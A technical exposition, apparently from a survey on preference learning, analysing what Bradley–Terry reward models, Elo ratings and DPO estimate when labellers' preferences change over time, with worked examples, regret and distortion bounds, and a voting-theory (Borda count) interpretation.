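In simulations, Shen and colleagues' 90% intervals contained the true weights, after scaling by the temperature, 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25. However, the simulated data came from the same model and prior that the method assumes. Their practical tests depend less on the model being correct, because language models simulated the users and some of the users' preferences did not correspond directly to any of the quality measures. With 100 comparisons per user, the users preferred the personalized blend to an equal blend in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1%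 for image captions and 64.3% for stories. So the fitted weights can be useful even when the model is only approximate, though each simulated user's preferences stayed fixed.

### Elo ratings and regret

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, updates ratings after every game instead of fitting all the games together. If the ratings give player $i$ a probability $p$ of beating $j$, and $o$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the update is

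$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,(o - p), \qquad \theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\,(o - p),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the rating gap is $p - o$, so each update moves the two ratings a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on that game. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, point out that this is online gradient descent, a standard algorithm that comes with guarantees for arbitrary sequences of data.

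Those guarantees concern regret. Write $\ell_n(\theta)$ for the log loss on game $n$ and $\theta_n$ for the ratings just before it. Then

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(\theta_n) = \min_{\theta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(\theta) + \text{Regret}_N.$$

The minimum is the total loss of the maximum likelihood fit, the best fixed ratings in hindsight. Tang and colleagues call it the misspecification error, although it also includes loss from the unavoidable randomness of the results. Regret is the additional loss from predicting each game before seeing the later ones.

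They show that with suitable step sizes the average regret per game is at most a constant times $\sqrt{m/N}$ for $m$ players and $N$ games, even if players' skills change and the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. With the limits they use for the ratings, the constant is about 21. For 1.49 million votes on 129 language models, the bound is 0.20 per vote. For 11.6 million chess games among 185,000 players, it is 2.7 per game, but giving each player a 50% chance in every game gives a loss of only 0.69 per game, so the theorem can't explain why Elo predicts chess well.

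The experiments are better evidence. Tang and colleagues used eight datasets on which their tests rejected the Bradley–Terry model, and they had each method predict every result before seeing it. Glicko and TrueSkill are similar to Elo but also track the uncertainty of each rating. Elo2k gives each player two lists of numbers instead of one rating, so it can represent circular preferences. The pairwise method predicts from the past win rate of each pair.

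| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Best of Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
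| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| LLM Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

A single rating per player predicts best in seven of the eight datasets. Plain Elo is slightly behind Elo2k on chess and Go, but TrueSkill beats both. On LLM Arena, where people vote for one of two language models' answers, Elo's loss is 0.6607 and the pairwise method's is 0.6619. This difference is small even compared with their improvement of about 0.03 over coin flips.

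Richer models predict better when there is enough data for each player. They can fit the results at least as well in hindsight, but they have more to learn and make more mistakes while learning. Tang and colleagues found that these mistakes typically outweigh any improvement in fit below about 2,000 games per player. When they restricted online chess variants to the 2,862 players with at least 10,000 games, Elo2k predicted better than Elo. LLM Arena is an exception, because it has plenty of data but Elo2k gains almost nothing from its extra flexibility, with a best fit in hindsight hardly better than Elo's.

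These results support using a Bradley–Terry model when labels are scarce, but they are weaker evidence about its limit. With unlimited data from a fixed pool, the pairwise method would predict at least as well as $\theta^*$, because it can reproduce any set of win frequencies. None of the richer methods in the table models time explicitly, so the experiment doesn't test whether using the dates would help.

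Because Elo keeps adjusting, it can predict better than any fixed ratings when preferences drift, which makes its regret negative. In the example with gaps of 2 and 0, with long periods and small steps, Elo's loss would be close to 0.53 per label, compared with 0.62 for the best fixed gap, so its regret would be about −0.09 per label. Elo's gap would end near 0, while the best fixed gap is 0.80. Tang and colleagues argue that Elo converges to the maximum likelihood fit as data accumulate, but this requires the distribution of games to stay the same. In their simulations with changing skills and opponents of similar rank, Elo still predicted reasonably well while Elo2k got much worse. That result supports ratings that adapt, and only indirectly supports a single fixed summary.

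### How precisely the labels determine the summary

A useful summary also needs a standard error. The usual formula assumes that the model is right, and the sandwich formula drops that assumption. *5601 Notes* (Geyer, 2003) derives the sandwich formula in general, but one pair is enough to see how it works.

Let $y$ be 1 when a person chooses the detailed answer and 0 otherwise. The fitted gap $\hat d$ matches the observed frequency $\bar y$, and the limiting gap $d^*$ matches the pooled frequency $P$. For a large sample the two are close, so a first-order expansion gives

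$$\hat d - d^* \approx \frac{\bar y - P}{J}, \qquad J = \sigma'(d^*) = P(1-P).$$

$J$ is the curvature of the expected loss. If $V$ is $N$ times the variance of $\bar y$, then

$$N\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat d) \approx \frac{V}{J^2}.$$

With several parameters, $J$ and $V$ are matrices and the formula becomes $J^{-1} V J^{-1}$. If the model is right and the labels are independent draws from it, $V = J$ and the formula reduces to the usual $J^{-1}$.

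With gaps of 2 and 0 again and half of the labels from each period, the pooled frequency is 0.690, so $J = 0.214$ and the usual formula gives a variance per label of $1/0.214 = 4.7$. If the company decided in advance to collect exactly half of the labels in each period, the label variance is $0.881 \times 0.119 = 0.105$ in the first period and 0.25 in the second. $V$ is the average of these two variances, 0.177, so the variance per label is $0.177/0.214^2 = 3.9$.

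If the dates are random instead, with each label having an independent 50% chance of coming from each period, every label is an independent draw with probability 0.690. Then $V = J$ and the usual figure of 4.7 is correct. The additional 0.8 comes from chance variation in the period shares. If the first period happens to supply 52% of the labels, for example, the fitted gap will be slightly larger.

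In *Models as Approximations I*, Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) separate the same two sources of variation in linear regression. One is noise in the outcome, and the other arises when a misspecified model is fitted to randomly drawn inputs. Here the corresponding input is the date, which the model omits.

An analyst who doesn't know the labels' dates can't calculate the 3.9. The standard sandwich estimate replaces $V$ with the average squared residual. For one pair, that average is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, so the estimate always agrees with the usual formula. If the company fixed the shares in advance, both slightly overstate the standard error. With 10,000 labels, they give 0.022 instead of 0.020.

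With three options, the usual formula can be wrong even when the dates are random. The table gives the variances per label for the pool of A, B and C, where "fixed" means the company chose the number of labels for each pair in each period.

| Fitted gap | Usual formula | Random pairs and dates | Fixed pairs and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9.2 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| A over C | 10.5 | 11.1 | 8.2 |

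For random pairs and dates, the usual formula gives a standard error that is slightly too high for one gap and slightly too low for the other. It can be much further off in other models. Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in each of 505 Los Angeles census tracts on features of the tracts. The sandwich standard error was 1.84 times the usual one for the share of industrial property and 0.58 times the usual one for median income.

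### Freedman's objection

The statistician David Freedman doubted that such corrections achieve much. In *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009, first published in 2006), he argued that if the model is nearly correct, so are the usual standard errors, and the sandwich estimator is hardly needed. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich estimator may correct the variance, but the parameters themselves are probably "meaningless–except perhaps as descriptive statistics". Buja and colleagues quote him asking more bluntly why anyone in applied work should care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

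Both halves of the argument apply to pooled preferences. The three-option pool is almost a Bradley–Terry model, and with random pairs and dates the sandwich estimator changes the estimated variances by only 2% to 5%. The other half applies to the pair whose gap is 5 for 40% of the labels and −2 for the rest. With a million labels, the 95% confidence interval for the fitted gap would run from −0.13 to −0.12. This interval is valid, but it doesn't show that labellers strongly favoured the detailed answer in one period and clearly favoured the brief one in the other.

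Buja and colleagues reply that flawed models are unavoidable, because analysts may fail to notice a flaw or may accept it for the sake of a simple description. They argue that a parameter that gives the best approximation isn't wrong in itself but needs a useful interpretation. For linear regression with a single input, they interpret the fitted slope as a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of data points, with more weight on pairs that are farther apart horizontally. The fitted slope therefore describes the overall direction of a relationship even when the relationship is curved. They concede that sometimes there is no overall direction, as with a symmetric U-shaped curve. Preferences that reverse from +1 to −1 halfway through are a similar case.

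Freedman's exception for descriptive statistics allows the summary view, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how the fitted scores are used. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot did in last year's votes needs only a good summary of those votes. A developer who trains a language model on the scores is treating them as a measure of what people want, and a low log loss on the pooled data doesn't justify that. The developer needs an interpretation in terms of the preferences themselves to meet Buja and colleagues' standard. Their weighted average of slopes suggests trying a weighted average of the periods' utility gaps.

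## The view that the limit is an average of the changing utilities

For one pair of options, the fitted utility gap is always a weighted average of the gaps in each period. On the averaging view, the same is true of all the utilities at once, and the fit estimates what people wanted on average while the labels were collected.

Developers have some reason to want such an average. Suppose labellers reported each response's utility as a number instead of comparing pairs of responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a least-squares fit to these ratings would converge to each response's utility averaged over whatever the fit leaves out. If it leaves out the date, the result is the response's average utility over the period.

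Shirali and colleagues give a second reason, which concerns different types of people who share one language model. Labels determine each type's utilities only up to an added constant, so a rule for combining the types' utilities should rank the options the same way whatever constants we add. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum does this. A rule that favours the option with the highest minimum utility, for example, can change its ranking. Suppose one type gives the detailed and brief answers utilities of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. Adding 5 to the second type's utilities makes the detailed answer win, while adding 5 to the first type's makes the brief answer win.

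This argument applies to periods as well as people, but it doesn't determine how much weight each period should get. Shirali and colleagues weight all users equally because any other choice would need a strong justification. A period's weight depends on how many labels the company happened to collect then, which is a much weaker reason to count its preferences more.

### Deriving the weights

Suppose utilities are linear in some features of the responses, such as length or the number of examples. Let $x$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $\theta^{(t)}$ be the coefficients in period $t$, so that the utility gap in that period is $\theta^{(t)}\cdot x$. This includes the case where every option has its own utility. There, $x$ has one entry per option, equal to 1 for the first option in the comparison, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest.

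At the minimum of the expected log loss, the prediction errors cancel after weighting by the features:

$$\sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\left(\sigma(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x) - \sigma(\theta^*\cdot x)\right)x\right] = 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ averages over the comparisons made in period $t$. By the mean value theorem, the difference between two values of the logistic function equals the difference between their gaps times a slope:

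$$\sigma(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x) - \sigma(\theta^*\cdot x) = s_t(x)\,(\theta^{(t)}-\theta^*)\cdot x.$$

Here $s_t(x)$ is the average slope of the logistic curve between the fitted gap and the period's gap. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for $\theta^*$ gives

$$\theta^* = \Big(\sum_t A_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t A_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad A_t = w_t\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[s_t(x)\,x x^\top\right].$$

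The limit is therefore a matrix-weighted average of the periods' coefficients. A period gets more weight if it supplies more labels, if its gaps fall where the logistic curve is steep, and if people compared responses whose features differed a lot. (When every option has its own utility, we have to fix the level first, or the sum of the matrices has no inverse.)

The formula is exact, but we can't use it to compute the fit directly, because the slopes depend on $\theta^*$. It also assumes that every period's utilities are linear in the same features the model uses. For a neural network that learns its own features, this description holds only as an approximation.

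### Strong preferences get less weight

With one pair, the features cancel and the matrices become ordinary numbers. Take the case with gaps of 5 and −2 and shares of 0.4 and 0.6, where the fitted gap is −0.12. The pooled frequency is 46.9%. The average slope between the fitted gap and the first period's gap is

$$s_1 = \frac{0.993-0.469}{5+0.12} = 0.102,$$

while for the second period it is 0.186. Multiplying by the shares gives 0.041 and 0.112, so the first period counts for 27% of the total, although it supplied 40% of the labels. The weighted average is then $0.27\times 5 - 0.73\times 2$, which reproduces the fitted gap up to rounding.

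The same calculation for several one-pair cases gives these weights:

| Period gaps | Share of first period | Average gap | Fitted gap | Weight of first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 11 and −9 | 50% | 1 | 0.0002 | 45% |
| 5 and −2 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.12 | 27% |
| 50 and −2 | 40% | 18.8 | −0.11 | 3.6% |
| −10 and 2 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.34 | 5.5% |

The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.10 at a gap of 2, and less than 0.01 at a gap of 5. Once people almost always choose the same option in a period, strengthening their preference hardly changes the labels, so the fitted gap barely moves and that period's weight in the average falls. Raising the first period's gap from 5 to 50, for example, lowers its weight from 27% to 3.6%.

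In the three-option example, the first period's utilities are 4, 2 and 0 and the second period's are all zero, so the fit is a scaled-down version of the first period. Its A–B gap of 0.63 is 31% of the first period's gap of 2. This is lower than the first period's 40% weight when people compared only A and B, because the first period's gap of 4 between A and C lies on a flatter part of the curve.

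Whether this is a fault depends on the application. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. The low-income minority benefit greatly from information about Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, while the majority find it slightly annoying. Including the information gives higher average utility, but the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out. The researchers also point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a fit that discounts strong preferences partly protects against this.

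### Small drifts

The averaging view is most accurate when preferences change little. If people also compare the same pairs at the same rates in every period, the slopes $s_t(x)$ are nearly equal across periods, and each $A_t$ is roughly its period share times a common matrix. That matrix cancels, leaving $\theta^* \approx \sum_t w_t\theta^{(t)}$. The error is of the order of the square of the drift, so halving a small drift cuts the error to about a quarter.

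For one pair we can calculate the leading error. As before, the pooled frequency is approximately $\sigma(\bar d) + \tfrac12\sigma''(\bar d)\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$, where $\bar d$ is the average gap. Expanding the fitted model's prediction gives $\sigma(\bar d) + \sigma'(\bar d)(d^*-\bar d)$. The two have to be equal, and for the logistic function $\sigma''/\sigma' = 1-2\sigma = -\tanh(\bar d/2)$, so

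$$d^* \approx \bar d - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(d)\,\tanh(\bar d/2).$$

For equal shares with gaps of 2 and 0, the average is 1 and the variance is 1. The approximation is $1 - 0.5\times 0.462 = 0.77$, compared with the exact 0.80. With gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, it is much closer: 0.942, compared with the exact 0.945. The gaps of 5 and −2 are far outside the approximation's range, and it gives −1.43 when the fitted gap is −0.12.

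The correction vanishes when the average gap is zero and approaches half the variance when the average gap is large.

### When a coefficient leaves its range

An ordinary weighted average lies between the values it averages. When the model has several parameters, an individual coefficient in the limit can fall outside the range of its values across the periods, even if people compare the same pairs in every period.

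Suppose a response's utility depends on how many examples it contains and on whether it ends with a summary. In the first half of data collection, each example adds 2 to the utility and a summary adds 0.2. In the second half, labellers no longer care about examples, but a summary still adds 0.2. In each period, half of the comparisons are between responses that differ only by one example. In the rest, one response has two more examples than the other and is the only one with a summary.

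The first kind of comparison has gaps of 2 and 0, and a pooled log-odds of 0.80. The second has gaps of 4.2 and 0.2, and a pooled frequency of 76.8%, which is a log-odds of 1.19. The model has two coefficients to fit two frequencies, so it matches both exactly. It assigns 0.80 to an example and $1.19 - 2\times 0.80 = -0.41$ to a summary. Summaries had a small positive value throughout, but a language model trained on these scores would learn to leave them out.

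Each kind of comparison does have a fitted gap between its two period values. The first period's weight is 40% for the one-example comparisons but only 25% for the others, where its preference is stronger. The summary coefficient is a difference between gaps averaged with different weights. In matrix form, the first period's normalized weight is

$$\Big(\sum_t A_t\Big)^{-1}A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0 \\ -0.30 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

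with examples first and summaries second. The −0.30 means that each unit of utility per example in the first period lowers the fitted value of a summary by 0.30.

Something similar happens when each option has its own utility. Suppose people compare only A with C and B with C, equally often. A's utility exceeds B's by 1 in both periods, but C gets worse, so B's gap over C grows from 0 to 4 and A's from 1 to 5. If each period supplies half the data, the fitted gaps over C are 1.05 for B and 1.83 for A. The fit therefore puts A ahead of B by 0.78 instead of 1.

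Econometricians have long studied this problem, mostly in linear models. Chamberlain and Leamer (1976) bounded matrix-weighted averages of two vectors for certain classes of weights that arise in Bayesian regression. Leamer (1982), in *Sets of Posterior Means with Bounded Variance Priors*, showed that bounding the variance matrices confines the average to an ellipsoid, which limits the coefficients jointly rather than one at a time. James and Venables (1993), in *Matrix Weighting of Several Regression Coefficient Vectors*, illustrated what they call a "range anomaly", which arises when an analyst ignores real variation between samples.

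The closest parallel to pooled labels is the pooled regression in Winkelmann's *Neglected Heterogeneity, Simpson's Paradox, and the Anatomy of Least Squares* (2024). When a regression combines two groups, its coefficients are a matrix-weighted average of the groups' coefficients, and a combined coefficient can have the opposite sign from the same coefficient in both groups. Winkelmann gives conditions for this reversal with two groups and two regressors, and uses an investment equation and a comparison of men's and women's earnings to show that it matters in practice.

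With a single feature, a Bradley–Terry fit stays within the range of the changing utilities because it averages them with positive weights. The average can still be misleading if how much people value the feature changes together with the feature's spread. *OLS with Heterogeneous Coefficients* (Mittag, 2025) shows that the bias in ordinary least squares depends on the covariance between the slopes and the squared regressor. A similar bias could arise in preference data if people compared responses of very different lengths just when they cared most about length.

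### When the fit ranks options by average utility

A developer who only wants the best response needs the right ranking and can tolerate errors in the sizes of the utility gaps. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a certain condition is sufficient for the fitted model to rank options by average utility. They write each option's utility as its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. The condition is that the deviations are independent across options and identically distributed, and that the difference between two of them has some probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero on either side. The theorem also assumes that the compared pairs are drawn uniformly at random. In their setup a person always chooses the option with the higher utility at that moment, so the randomness of Bradley–Terry labels counts as part of the deviations.

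The condition is plausible when many small influences push each option's utility up and down separately. It is much less plausible when preferences change from one period to the next, because a change of instructions affects many options at once. With only two preference states, it can't hold unless the gaps between utilities stay the same. If A's and B's utilities both change, the date determines both deviations, so they are not independent. If only A's changes, the deviations have different distributions.

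The condition isn't necessary, though. With one pair and two equal periods, the fitted gap always has the same sign as the average gap. Small drifts also preserve the ranking whenever the average gaps are large compared with the approximation errors.

A synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the ranking can go wrong. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 always has utility $a$, while an option from 0.8 up has utility $2a$ or 0, depending on a fair coin flip that isn't included in the model's input. Average utility is $a$ for every option, so the ranking should be numerical order. The fitted utilities departed from this order at the upper end, where utility depends on the coin. The option 0.9 wins 90% of its comparisons when the coin is favourable and 10% when it isn't, so it wins half overall. The option 0.4 also wins half, so the fit ranks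 the two as equals.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can rank some options in the opposite order to their average utilities, even when most of the labels in every pair favour the option with the higher average. This happens because the fit orders options by win share when everyone compares all pairs equally often, and an option's win share depends on its results against all its opponents.

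### Correcting the fit to first order

Shirali and colleagues treat the gap between the fit and the average as an approximation error that they can reduce. They work with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The model's own probabilities, relative to those it had before training, define an implied utility for each response. Standard DPO treats the average probability $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(d)]$ as if it were $\sigma(\bar d)$. Their correction adds the variance term, so the predicted frequency becomes

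$$\sigma(h) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V,$$

where $h$ is the gap between the implied utilities, $V$ is the variance of the true gap across people, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Theory suggests $\alpha = 1$, and $\alpha = 0$ gives standard DPO.

$V$ can be estimated from repeated labels by the same person, but not from anonymous labels. Let $p$ be a random person's probability of choosing the first response. If the same person compares the same two responses twice, and the answers are independent given that person's preferences, both answers favour the first response with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[p]^2$ gives the variance of $p$, and dividing that by the squared slope $\sigma'(h)^2$ gives the approximate variance of the gap.

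When preferences change, the two labels would have to come from the same period. For gaps of 2 and 0, the variance of the two probabilities is 0.036, and solving for $h$ gives a corrected gap of 1.01, compared with 0.80 from the uncorrected fit and a true average of 1. The correction is less reliable for large reversals. For gaps of 5 and −2, it gives 1.33, which has the correct sign but is well above the average of 0.8.

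In a simulation with three types of people, responses on either side of the middle had the highest average reward, but standard DPO favoured the middle. The corrected version favoured both sides at $\alpha = 1$, and larger values of $\alpha$ brought it closer to the optimal policy.

More information makes it possible to recover the average exactly. Shirali and colleagues suppose that one person of every type judges each pair, and they keep only the pairs on which everyone agrees. The odds that the unanimous answer is the first response are the product of the individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of the gaps. When preferences change over time, the equivalent is to ask about the same pair once in each period. With gaps of 5 and −2, the two answers agree on the detailed response 11.8% of the time and on the brief one 0.6% of the time. The log-odds between these outcomes are 3, and half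 of that is 1.5, the equally weighted average gap. The other 88% of the pairs go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of the kind they consider must discard disagreements to find the optimal policy.

In a test with Llama-3-8B, each simulated labeller preferred long, short or medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed in 93.9%. The ordinary fit to anonymous labels therefore came fairly close to the average ranking, at least for these three types of labeller.

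### How much average utility the fit can lose

A wrong ranking does little harm if its top option is nearly as good as the best one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the loss in average utility when people have different preferences. They assume utilities between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the better option. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited labels.

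Their main tool is a pair of straight-line bounds on the logistic curve. The curve's steepest slope is $1/4$, and its average slope from a gap of 0 to the largest possible gap $\beta$ is $\ell_\beta = (\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$. The ratio of these slopes,

$$K = \frac{1/4}{\ell_\beta} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

measures how far the curve departs from a straight line. If choice probabilities were linear in utilities, average win rates would reveal average utilities and nothing would be lost.

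Choosing the option with the highest fitted reward has a distortion of at most $K^2$. The proof reaches this bound by using the straight-line bounds twice. The first use shows that the chosen option can't be too much worse than the typical opponent, since it wins at least half of its comparisons. The second compares it with the best option, which wins no more often. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) tightens the bound to $2K$ when voters rank all the candidates, which corresponds to comparing all pairs equally often.

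Gölz and colleagues suggest $\beta = 4.6$, at which a person prefers the best possible option to the worst 99% of the time. Then $K$ is 2.34, the original bound is 5.5, and the tighter bound is 4.7. The option with the highest fitted reward therefore achieves at least 1/4.7, or 21%, of the best average utility when all pairs are compared equally often. The true worst case for the fitted reward is somewhat above 2.34, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$.

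No method can guarantee a distortion below $K$ from one label per person when there are many options. We can restate the proof's construction with periods. Suppose 2.3% of the labels come from a period in which one option has utility 1 and the rest have 0. The other 97.7% come from a period in which that option has utility 0 and the rest have 0.01. The short, strong preference and the long, weak one cancel, so every pooled frequency is 50% and the fit gives all the options the same utility. But the first option's average utility is 0.023 and each other option's is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34. The loss is large as a ratio but is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels don't determine where zero lies on that scale, so the ratio depends partly on where we choose to put it.

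The guarantee for fitted rewards gets much worse when developers keep the trained model close to its starting point, as they usually do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response C, which the starting model almost never produces. In 96% of the labels, C has utility 1, A has 0.22 and B has 0. In the remaining 4%, B has utility 1 and the others have 0. With $\beta = 4.6$, B beats C in 4.9% of comparisons and A beats C in 4.6%, so the fit puts B slightly above A. The trained model can't produce C often while staying close to its starting point, so training favours B over A, even though B's average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.21. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

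They find that Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no allowed alternative beats on average, keeps the distortion at $K$ even under the constraint. The method uses the pooled win rates directly instead of fitting a single set of utilities, so it avoids errors like the one between A and B.

### From people to periods

Shirali, Gölz and their colleagues write about people whose preferences differ. Most of their algebra requires only a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, so we can replace the proportion of people of each type with each period's share of the data. The straight-line bounds and the limits on distortion carry over if people compare the same pairs at the same rates in every period. If the mix of pairs changes along with preferences, the pooled frequencies no longer share the same weights, and the proofs don't apply as they stand.

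Gölz and colleagues assume one label per person to rule out inferring a person's type from several answers. For periods, a looser counterpart is a pool of labels without dates. Recorded dates would make the periods known groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one policy can achieve the guarantee of Nash learning for many known groups of users at once, without a large increase in data or computation. Such a policy would protect the average utility of each period separately, including the most recent one.

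Averaging utilities also requires a common scale. Between people, this means comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Between periods, the noise in the labels sets the scale, so the average also changes when labellers become more or less careful. If the utility gap between two options is 1 and labellers become twice as careful halfway through, the gap in the second half is 2 and the average over the whole period is 1.5, but the extra 0.5 comes only from their greater care.

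## The view that the limit is a vote among periods

On the voting view, each period is like a voter, and the fitted model ranks the options much as an election among the periods would. Many voting rules need only each voter's ranking of the options, whereas averaging utilities requires a common scale across periods, which the labels provide only roughly.

The vote is a Borda count. Each voter ranks the $m$ candidates, and a first place earns $m-1$ points, a second place $m-2$, and a last place none. A candidate's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals ranked below it, so its total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it would win across all the ballots. Dividing that total by the number of comparisons that include the candidate gives its win share, the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers it to a randomly chosen rival.

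### The win-share theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare every pair equally often, the fitted utilities rank the options by the share of comparisons each one wins. The theorem covers any hidden context, including the date, so it applies when preferences vary with the day of the week.

The proof starts from the matching of expected wins. When all pairs are equally frequent, the frequencies cancel and the condition becomes

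$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(\theta^*_i-\theta^*_j) = \sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij} = W_i,$$

where $W_i$ is option $i$'s win total. Now add $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if each option were also compared with itself. The sum on the left then runs over all the options, and we can write

$$f(\theta^*_i) = W_i+\tfrac12, \qquad f(x)=\sum_j\sigma(x-\theta^*_j).$$

The function $f$ is the same for every option and always increases with $x$, so one option has a higher fitted utility than another exactly when it has a higher win total. Because every option has $m-1$ opponents, ranking by win total is the same as ranking by win share.

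Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this short form of the proof and trace the matching condition to Zermelo. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues also allows a penalty on large utilities, which adds a multiple of $\theta^*_i$ to the left side, which remains increasing. Tang and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where each pair's frequency is the product of two numbers, one for each option. The win share then weights opponents by these numbers and counts a comparison of an option with itself as half a win. The theorem can fail under other comparison designs.

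The fit therefore respects unanimity. If A has a higher utility than B in every period, A beats B more often than not and does better than B against every other option, so its win share is higher. This guarantee requires a separate utility for each option. According to Halpern and colleagues, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank one response above another that everyone prefers. The fit that gave summaries a negative value had the same fault, since labellers slightly liked summaries in both periods.

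### An option that wins its comparisons and loses the vote

Suppose two periods supply equal numbers of labels, and people compare all pairs of X, Y and Z equally often. From the first period to the second, X's utility falls from 5 to 0, Y's stays at 2, and Z's rises from 0 to 1. The table gives the expected wins in 1,000 pooled comparisons of each pair.

| Option | Average utility | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Total wins | Fitted utility |
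|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.5 | – | 536 | 631 | 1,167 | 0.86 |
| Y | 2 | 464 | – | 806 | 1,270 | 1.01 |
| Z | 0.5 | 369 | 194 | – | 563 | 0 |

X has the highest average utility and wins most of its comparisons with each of the others, yet the fit puts Y first. X beats Y by 72 wins in their direct comparisons, but Y wins 175 more comparisons against Z than X does. Without the comparisons involving Z, the fit would have put X ahead of Y by 0.14, but with them it puts X behind by 0.15.

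Tang and colleagues identify a condition, strong stochastic transitivity, under which this can't happen. The options must have a ranking in which each does at least as well against every opponent as the options below it do. Sorting the options by win share then gives the same ranking. Each period here satisfies the condition, as any Bradley–Terry model does, but the pool does not, because X beats Y but wins only 63% of its comparisons with Z, while Y wins 81% of its own.

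Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and so the Condorcet winner, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6, with 2 for green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a reason to replace the fitted reward with a maximal lottery, which chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Gölz and colleagues note that Nash learning from human feedback coincides with this rule, so without other constraints it would choose X from the pool above.

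The way labels are combined also affects how the periods' preferences are counted. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority answer. If they take the majority over labels from both periods, X wins all its comparisons and comes first. If they take it within each period, the first period's ranking is X, Y, Z and the second's is Y, Z, X. An ordinary Borda count then puts Y first with 3 points, ahead of X with 2 and Z with 1.

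Pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to compute the result of every voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that among rules that give points for each place in a ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one whose result can be computed from pairwise frequencies. Counting first choices, for instance, requires knowing which answers came from the same voter or period.

### Why a vote discounts intensity

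A second result by Siththaranjan and colleagues, their Proposition 3.5, compares win share with average utility directly. It assumes that people always choose the option with the higher utility at that moment. Applied to periods, it states that

$$\text{win share of } i = \sum_t w_t\,F_t\!\left(u^{(t)}_i\right),$$

where $F_t(x)$ is the fraction of options whose utility in period $t$ is below $x$, with ties counting half. (An option's comparison with itself again counts as half a win, which does not affect the order.) Average utility is the same sum with $u^{(t)}_i$ in place of $F_t(u^{(t)}_i)$. The vote therefore replaces each utility by its percentile among the options in that period. Once an option is ahead of all the others, raising its utility further has no effect. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed, $F_t$ is an S-shaped curve that compresses both extremes.

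Bradley–Terry labels are noisier than the proposition assumes, but the formula still holds if we replace $F_t$ by the smoother function

$$G_t(x) = \frac1m\sum_j \sigma\!\left(x-u^{(t)}_j\right).$$

When choices are noiseless, a utility gap of 0.1 between two options counts as much as a gap of 10. Bradley–Terry labels make the vote less purely ordinal, because the size of the gap still matters when preferences are weak.

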